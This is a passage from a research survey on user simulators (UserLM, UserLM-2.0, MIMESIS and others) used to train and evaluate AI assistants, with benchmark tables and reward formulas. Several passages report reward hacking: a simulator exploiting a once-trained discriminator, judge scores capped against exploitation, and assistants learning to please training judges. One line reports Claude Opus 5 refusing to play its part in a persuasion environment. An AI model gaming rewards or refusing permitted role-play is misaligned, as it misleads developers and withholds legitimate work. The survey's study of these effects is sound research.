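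Another test scored simulators from 0 to 100 on whether they ended conversations where the real user had, penalizing both missed and premature endings. UserLM scored 63.5, and no prompted model scored above 15.3. An AI-text detector rated UserLM's opening messages about 80% likely to be human, compared with 90% for real users' and at most about 3% for prompted assistants'.

GPT-4o scored 74.6% as an assistant on a set of maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. Some of the drop may come from UserLM leaving out more of the task, though, since it conveyed only about three-quarters of the information and the GPT models about 85%. No people attempted the same conversations, so it isn't clear which score is closer to what GPT-4o would get with human users.

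Later comparisons were mixed. On the customer-service tasks, UserLM scored 62.0 on the likeness index, well below the best prompted models. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It was trained on chatbot logs, in which people seldom act as customers with an order number. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found that real users typed an average of 150 words per conversation, compared with 309 to 2,102 for prompted models and 90 for UserLM.

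### Twenty-four simulators compared with real users

A simulator can match real users on averages such as message length without matching their mix of behaviours. If half of real users are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that is always moderately talkative has the right average but resembles neither group. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to detect this mismatch. The team, from the University of Illinois, Microsoft Research and Berkeley, tested 24 simulators on coding and writing.

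For each subject they took 5,000 WildChat conversations and gave the person's goal in each one to every simulator, which then talked to a fixed assistant. Another language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, covering the following:

- how the user made requests
- how the user responded to the assistant
- how the user gave background information
- the user's style of communication
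- what each message did, such as informing or agreeing, according to two standard labelling schemes.

A second program turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers. It then grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters, each representing one way of behaving.

Let *P(c)* be the share of real conversations that fall in cluster *c*, and *Q(c)* the share of simulated ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with the average of the two, *M*:

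$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical. If there were only two clusters, curt and chatty, and 80% of real users but only 20% of simulated users were curt, it would be 0.19.

The researchers also matched each conversation with one in which someone else had a similar goal, to see how much two groups of real people differ. The table shows some of the results.

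| Who played the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM, trained | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM, trained | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM, mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Even the best simulators were far from real users, and every simulator did worse on writing than on coding. UserLM came closest on writing, but its training data overlaps with the test conversations, which probably inflates its score. The simulators were fairly close to people in how they made requests and gave background, and furthest from them in style and in the purpose of each message. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike exchanges and often added thanks, greetings and farewells that real users leave out.

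The result depends on a language model's descriptions, so the researchers had fifteen annotators check the clusters. The annotators saw sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When the researchers compared the raw text instead, every simulator looked close to real users, because conversations on the same subject share many words.

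The researchers combined two simulators by picking one at random for each conversation. This can help when each covers behaviours that the other lacks. Under the formula, a mixture always scores at least as well as the average of its two parts, so it should be compared with the better of the two. On coding, adding GPT-5.4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the score from 0.246 to 0.226, which closes about a tenth of the distance to real users. Adding UserLM to Gemini gave the best writing score in the table but slightly worsened the coding score. Mixing Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved alike, was worse than using Gemma alone.

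### Staying on task and sounding natural

Trained simulators sound more like people than prompted models do, but they tend to lose track of what they are supposed to ask for. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) broke 2,000 test intents into *sub-goals*, the separate things the person wanted. UserLM, a trained simulator, passed for human in 50.2% of conversations but mentioned only 64.2% of the sub-goals. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play a user, mentioned 79.7% of them but passed for human in 10.2% of conversations.

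Their new simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts with cloning on WildChat and then learns by reinforcement learning. It talks to an assistant, and the whole conversation earns the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \cdot \big(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}\big).$$

*Quality* is 0 if the simulator copies out its intent, repeats itself or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of sub-goals that a language-model judge finds in the simulator's messages. The judge sees the sub-goals but the simulator sees only the vaguer intent, so the simulator gains little by paraphrasing its instructions. *Termination* is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after every sub-goal has come up, −0.2 if it stops sooner, and 0 if it never stops. *Naturalness* is 1 if a discriminator classifies the user's messages as probably real, and 0 otherwise.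 A conversation that mentions four of five sub-goals, passes the discriminator and ends too soon scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6, or 0 if the simulator also copies out the intent.

Gul and colleagues used a discriminator to reward the setter for behaviour that looked human, whereas DeepMind's 2020 discriminator rewarded the solver. Their discriminator is a small network that sees the intent and the user's messages. They retrained it every 25 steps on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, and drew half of its examples from the most recent steps.

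They also trained versions with other naturalness rewards. In the table, a conversation passes for human if at least one of three detectors rates it 0.5 or higher. The last column gives the combined measure, validity.

| Training | Passed for human | Sub-goals mentioned | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 68.2% | 76.0% | 27.8% |
| + reinforcement learning, no naturalness reward | 42.0% | 90.4% | 20.7% |
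| + discriminator trained once | 11.3% | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| + language-model judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 91.6% | 10.5% |
| + language-model judge, picking the real user | 24.5% | 92.8% | 7.0% |
| + discriminator retrained every 25 steps (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 88.0% | 46.2% |

A discriminator trained only once was worse than no naturalness reward. In an early experiment, the simulator learned within 75 steps to get the full reward from such a discriminator by writing longer messages in fewer turns. The discriminator had learned to spot only the simulator's initial faults, so it couldn't recognize new ones. With retraining, each new trick stops earning reward soon after the simulator finds it.

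The poor results with language-model judges may not hold for every design. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with rewards from a judge that compared each simulated reply with the real person's and rated, from 1 to 7, which seemed more human. They capped the score at 5 because a higher score probably meant the model had exploited a weakness in the judge. People comparing the replies mistook the simulated one for the real one 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit, up from 49% and 41% before this training. The judge was far larger than the one Gul and colleagues used and saw earlier messages by the same person, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues also penalized replies of unusual length. Any of these differences could explain why their judge helped.

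### From 14.1% to 46.2%

Gul and colleagues count a simulated conversation as valid if it meets the quality standard, ends explicitly, mentions at least 80% of the sub-goals and passes for human. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, SFTUser-14B, from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Cloning alone reached 27.8%, so reinforcement learning accounts for a little over half of the increase.

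The improvement from reinforcement learning came almost entirely from staying on task. Coverage, quality and proper endings all rose by at least 12 points, but the rate of passing for human rose by less than 4. That last measure is also lenient, because a simulator passes if it fools any one detector. On the strictest detector, which Gul and colleagues trained separately to recognize each simulator, the average score fell from 25.3 after cloning to 9.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 96.4 for real conversations. Using a retrained discriminator as a reward thus kept the simulator much more natural than the other rewards did, but it still lost some naturalness.

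Real conversations were valid only 80.2% of the time, partly because the automatic judges make mistakes. UserLM-2.0 fell behind real conversations as tasks became more complex. For intents with one sub-goal, UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid 91% of the time and real ones 88%. For intents with seven sub-goals, the figures were 13% and 82%. UserLM-2.0 also used a median of 59 words to convey each sub-goal, compared with 34 for people.

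The simulator costs an estimated 11 cents per hundred conversations, compared with $205 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer could generate several conversations and keep the valid ones. But this filter would discard most of the complicated tasks, leaving a set easier than what people ask for. UserLM-2.0 also learned only from chats with one assistant, so it has had no practice inspecting files or checking an agent's work.

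### What likeness scores leave out

Simulators' rankings depend on how their likeness to users is measured. HumanLM, a model trained to reflect users' goals and opinions, nearly matched the best simulator on coding in the study by Mehri and colleagues. It scored 46.9 on the customer-service index, the lowest of the four specialized models, and produced valid conversations 0.2% of the time in tests by Gul and colleagues. The tasks differed, but a developer choosing by one score could easily reject a simulator that does well on another.

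Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested measures for evaluating simulated users by planting ten faults in the users. They changed some users' goals, removed their requirements, or told them to approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures each caught only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores were higher for the users who approved broken work than for the unaltered ones. The researchers' own set caught all ten, but they had also designed the faults. Of the six simulators they then compared, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

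*SimEval-IR* (2026) tested how well measures of simulated searchers' likeness to real ones predicted whether the simulated searchers would rank search systems correctly. The best measure explained only about 18% of the variation when the researchers pooled their datasets.

A likeness score also can't show which differences matter for training. One simulated user might never say thank you but correct the assistant's mistakes as often as people do, while another thanks the assistant as people do but never corrects it. Both could be equally far from real users on the same measure, yet an assistant that practised with the second wouldn't learn to handle a complaint. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a more targeted test, which checks on 4,000 conversations whether simulators criticize the assistant when the real user did.

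Even if a user simulator imitated people perfectly, the assistant's reward would still have to come from something else, usually another language model, which has its own faults. To find out whether a simulator makes an assistant more useful, researchers have to train one assistant with it and another with a different simulator, then ask people which assistant they prefer.

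## Assistants trained on simulated users and judged by real people (2026)

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues at Berkeley trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. They then asked 283 people to compare two of the trained assistants with each other and with the untrained original.

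### One assistant, four simulated users

The assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, has 3 billion parameters and could already hold a conversation. The simulated users all ran on a related model with 14 billion parameters. For each practice conversation, the simulated user received the intent behind a WildChat conversation, which the assistant did not see. The two talked for up to five rounds, a limit that 91% of WildChat conversations stay within.

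Two other language models judged each conversation, scoring from 0 to 10 how well the assistant had served the intent. The assistant's reward was the average of the two scores. Training compared the rewards of five conversations from each starting point. Training each assistant took about 100,000 conversations and three days.

The four simulated users differed in how they produced the person's messages. Most earlier researchers had used *basic role-play*, in which a prompt tells the model to act as a person who puts in little effort and sometimes makes mistakes, and the model writes every message. *Role-play with real openings* starts with a real person's first message, and the prompted model writes the rest. *Role-play with personas* adds a random personality, such as an impatient person or a careless typist. The *fine-tuned* simulator also starts with a real first message, but the rest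 come from a model trained to imitate people in the same way as UserLM, using 268,636 WildChat conversations.

The fine-tuned simulator therefore combines recycling and imitation. A person set the task in their own words, as in setter replay, and the model imitates only the follow-ups. Basic role-play also recycles a person's goal, as UserLM does, but the model makes up the wording and details. None of the four simulators invented tasks, so the experiment can't show whether an imitated setter could supply new ones.

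### Results on WildBench

WildBench is a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant sees a real conversation up to the person's last message and writes the next reply. Three language models not used in the training then check the reply against about 11 requirements specific to that conversation. One assistant beats another on a conversation if it meets more of the requirements.

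| Simulated user in training | First message | Later messages | Wins over the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | prompted model | prompted model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with real openings | real person | prompted model | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | real person | prompted model | 61.3% | 57.7% |
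| Fine-tuned | real person | model trained on people's messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Each assistant was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But the order was the same when Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size.

The second and third rows of the table differ only in the first message. Reusing real openings raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points. Keeping those openings and replacing the prompted model's follow-ups with imitated ones added another 4.9 points. By this estimate, real openings account for about 40% of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play, and imitated follow-ups for about 60%.

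The split is rough, since each score has a standard error of about one point. It also assumes that the two effects are additive. Imitated follow-ups might help less after a made-up opening, and none of the four simulators combined them. Personas added only 1.1 points to role-play with real openings, which is within the margin of error.

The advantage of the fine-tuned simulator depended heavily on the type of task. Compared with basic role-play, it raised the share of requirements the assistant met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on a maths problem depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve it, whereas success with a story depends on following what the person wants as the conversation goes on.

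### What people preferred

The researchers recruited the 283 participants online. Each participant worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They picked a topic that suited them and answered some questions about it, such as who would read the post. They then wrote to two anonymous assistants at once for at least five rounds. In each round they chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

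The assistant trained with basic role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one, so people could not tell that its training had helped. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with basic role-play. Each margin of error was about four points, so these two gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more attentive to what they had said earlier, though some found its responses too long. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained with basic role-play but thought it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

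This is the best evidence so far that a simulator that imitates people's messages makes a better training partner, because people judged the assistants and the researchers changed only the simulator. But the study has several features that limit how well the result generalizes. One is that all the tasks involved writing, where WildBench had shown the largest gaps, so a mix that included coding and maths would probably have shown a smaller advantage.

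The study also left out the assistant trained on real openings with role-played follow-ups. The 57.3% therefore combines the benefits of recycled openings and imitated follow-ups, and there is no way to tell from people's choices how much each contributed.

Because the conversation continued from the winning reply, each assistant often had to build on the other's reply. An assistant that asked a useful question could benefit from the answer only if the person had preferred the question to the other assistant's full draft. The study therefore measured the quality of single replies better than the ability to steer a whole conversation.

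### Testing an assistant with an unfamiliar user

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with every simulated user, including ones it hadn't trained with. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer ChatGPT models. The table shows some of the judges' average scores, rescaled from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
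|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with basic role-play scored almost as well as any other when tested with the simulator it had trained on, but fell far behind with a more realistic one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest with all the simulated users. A team that tested its assistant only with its training simulator, as earlier researchers often did, would have missed the difference.

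The gap also grew as conversations got longer. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, every assistant's scores fell in later rounds, but they fell faster for the one trained on role-played follow-ups. Its training had included no messages like the simulator's, so one awkward turn could lead to another.

Suh and colleagues propose this test as a practical substitute for a study with people. It identified the assistant that people preferred, but it exaggerated the benefit of basic role-play training. That training raised the score by 20 points with the simulator used in training and by 12 with the more realistic ones, yet people saw no improvement. The test and the training used the same judges, so the assistants had probably learned to get high scores from those judges.

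### Larger simulators

Stronger assistants aren't reliably better at imitating users, but they might still be better training partners. To test this, the researchers trained more assistants with larger or newer models playing the user. In role-play with personas, assistants trained with the original model had a win rate of 61.3% over the untrained assistant. The win rate was 60.0% with a newer model of the same size and 63.3% with one that had 32 billion parameters, and none of the differences was significant.

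Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Suh and colleagues attribute the increase to closer imitation, since the larger simulators predicted people's words better. The results fit this explanation only loosely, because prediction improved most between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where perplexity fell from 4.85 to 4.22 but the win rate rose only 0.5 percentage points. Between 14 and 32 billion, perplexity fell only to 4.01, but the win rate rose 6.6 points.

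The paper also compared nine measures of how closely a simulator resembles people with the quality of the assistants trained on it. Closeness in meaning, the spread of message lengths and stopping at the right time roughly matched the ranking of the assistants, but average word length and capitalization did not.

An exploratory experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) supports the result for prompted simulators. The experiment compared two customer-service agents, one trained with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b playing the customer and the other with gpt-oss-120b. After four rounds of training, each agent did better than the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, so neither size of simulator was better in both tests. However, each agent had only one training run, and the differences were no larger than the usual variation between tests.

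### Practice on recorded conversations, with no simulator

In an appendix, Suh and colleagues compare simulated users with reusing recorded conversations directly. The second method cuts each WildChat conversation just after each of the person's messages, so a conversation with three such messages yields three exercises. In each exercise, the assistant sees everything up to that point, including ChatGPT's earlier replies, and writes the next reply. The judges and the training algorithm are the same as with simulated users.

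Each exercise stops after one reply from the assistant, unlike in DeepMind's setter replay, so the recording never has to fit the new assistant's behaviour. But the assistant gets no practice using the answers to its questions, and the judges can reward a question only for how useful it looks.

On WildBench, the assistant trained on recorded conversations did about as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. It met 61.0% of the requirements, compared with 61.5%, and won 49.3% of their direct comparisons. It beat every assistant trained with role-play, winning 63.0% of comparisons against basic role-play, 57.3% against role-play with real openings and 57.9% against role-play with personas. For a team without a fine-tuned simulator, reusing recorded conversations would have been a better choice than role-play, and it needs no second model to play the user.

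In conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored slightly higher than the assistant trained on recordings, by 0.9 to 2.2 points depending on who played the user. When the two fine-tuned simulators played the user, it scored 82.5 and 82.8, while the assistant trained on recordings scored 80.9 both times.

Each test favours a different method. WildBench asks for a single reply to a recorded conversation, which is what the assistant trained on recordings had practised, and it can't reward a question that helps later in the conversation. The conversation test uses simulated users and the judges from training, so it closely resembles the other assistant's practice. Suh and colleagues didn't include the assistant trained on recordings in their study with people, so nobody knows whether people would prefer it to the other assistant.

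Imitated users therefore matched recycled ones on a test of difficult requests, whereas DeepMind's imitated setters had produced weaker solvers on hard requests in 2022. One likely reason is that DeepMind's setters had to invent the hard requests, while in the Berkeley experiment a real person had already set every task and the simulator only had to continue the conversation.

The two methods can also be combined. A simulator trained on conversations with ChatGPT may become unreliable as the new assistant's replies grow less like ChatGPT's, and the assistant may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice conversation from a random point in a recorded one and letting the simulator continue for only a round or two. This would limit the errors, but shorter continuations would give the assistant less chance to learn that clarifying questions are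 worth asking.

### MIMESIS

In *MIMESIS*, a Meta project published in October, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that use tools and solve puzzles with a user's help. They found that newer models prompted to play the user still make such tasks too easy. An agent's success rate in customer service was about 20 points higher when one of three leading models played the customer than when a person did.

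Their simulated user, also called MIMESIS, has 9 billion parameters. It learned from recorded conversations, from people's own reports of what they were thinking as they typed, and from practice at 13 awkward habits, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard never mentioned. The team then froze it and trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to work with it in five environments, including travel planning and customer service. They trained a second copy of the agent the same way, but with a prompted GPT-5.5 as the user. The environments supplied the tasks and the rewards, so this experiment too changed only how the user behaved.

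The team tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new, with nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. On an overall score, the agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1, and the untrained agent scored about 18.5. The agent trained with MIMESIS beat the one trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

The improvement varied by environment. Averaged over the nine users, the score in the FunctionGym environment rose from 6.3 with GPT-5.5 as the training partner to 20.5 with MIMESIS. In customer service, the environment most like the work companies give agents, it rose only from 14.1 to 15.6. Every agent scored zero in the persuasion environment when Claude Opus 5 was the user, because Claude refused to play its part.

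Phan and colleagues also used the simulator to coach the agent. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message, such as that the agent has ignored a stated budget. After the conversation, another language model turns the thought and the message into a short note on how the agent's reply could have been better. A copy of the agent then rereads the same reply with the note in view, and each word *y* of the reply gets the weight

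$$g = \sigma\big(5\,[\ln \pi(y \mid \text{conversation},\ \text{note}) - \ln \pi(y \mid \text{conversation})]\big),$$

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the agent gives a word a probability of 0.4 without the note and 0.6 with it, the weight is 0.88. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is 0.12. Training then makes the agent more likely to use the words with high weights, in addition to learning from the reward. Coaching raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1, and the score rose with all nine users. In customer service, though, the average fell back to 14.3, about where GPT-5.5 had left it.

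A simulator trained to be uncooperative can also be too uncooperative. In one recorded conversation, a customer reluctant to share personal information asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave both and exchanged a desk lamp. Playing the same customer, MIMESIS kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer. An agent can learn little from such a conversation except that it can't help some customers.

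The trained agents were not tested with people. All nine users in the final comparison were language models, four of them trained to simulate users. Phan and colleagues adapted an earlier training procedure, UserRL, whose developers ran a preliminary study with only five participants, according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026).

### A simulated user that also grades the assistant

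In most of these experiments, one model plays the user and other, larger models judge the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, by Naous, Boutilier and colleagues at Google and Georgia Tech, the simulated user does both. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, and the rating serves as the reward.

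WildChat doesn't contain such ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from what people typed next. The simulator therefore learned one model's guesses about people's opinions. The researchers compared the simulator's ratings with those that people had given in 909 other conversations. The correlation was 0.38 for the simulator with 4 billion parameters and 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size, so the simulator is better than prompting but still a weak guide to what a particular person thought.

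The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with each of three 4-billion-parameter simulators. Each conversation began with a real person's first message, as in the Berkeley experiment, and the simulator wrote up to two more.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | WildBench requirements met | Computing (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% | – |
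| Prompted | separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | its own rating | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned | separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | its own rating | 41.4% | 2.45 |

Training without the separate judge took less than half the computing and produced an assistant at least as good. The differences in quality between the trained assistants are small, and repeated tests of the same assistant varied by as much as one point, so their ranking is uncertain.

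A fine-tuned simulator helped much less here than in the Berkeley experiment. With a separate judge, it beat the prompted simulator by 0.8 points. When Suh and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, their fine-tuned simulator beat role-play with real openings by 5.1 points. Their simulators were larger, and their conversations ran to five rounds instead of three. The gap between their assistants grew with conversation length, so a simulator that writes only two messages after a real opening may have too little influence to make much difference. The two teams also used different judges and prompts, so this explanation needs a direct test.

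The choice of judge had a larger effect than the choice of simulator. When Naous, Boutilier and colleagues replaced their 14-billion-parameter judge with a 3-billion-parameter one, the assistants met 32.5% of the requirements after training with the prompted simulator and 34.8% after training with the one that gives ratings. Both scores fell by six to seven points, several times the gap between the best and worst trained assistants in the table.

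Another language model scored these assistants, and no people compared them. The trained assistants' scores differed by at most 1.6 points. In the Berkeley study, basic role-play had raised the WildBench score by 2.5 points, but people who used that assistant for their writing preferred it to the untrained one no more often than chance.
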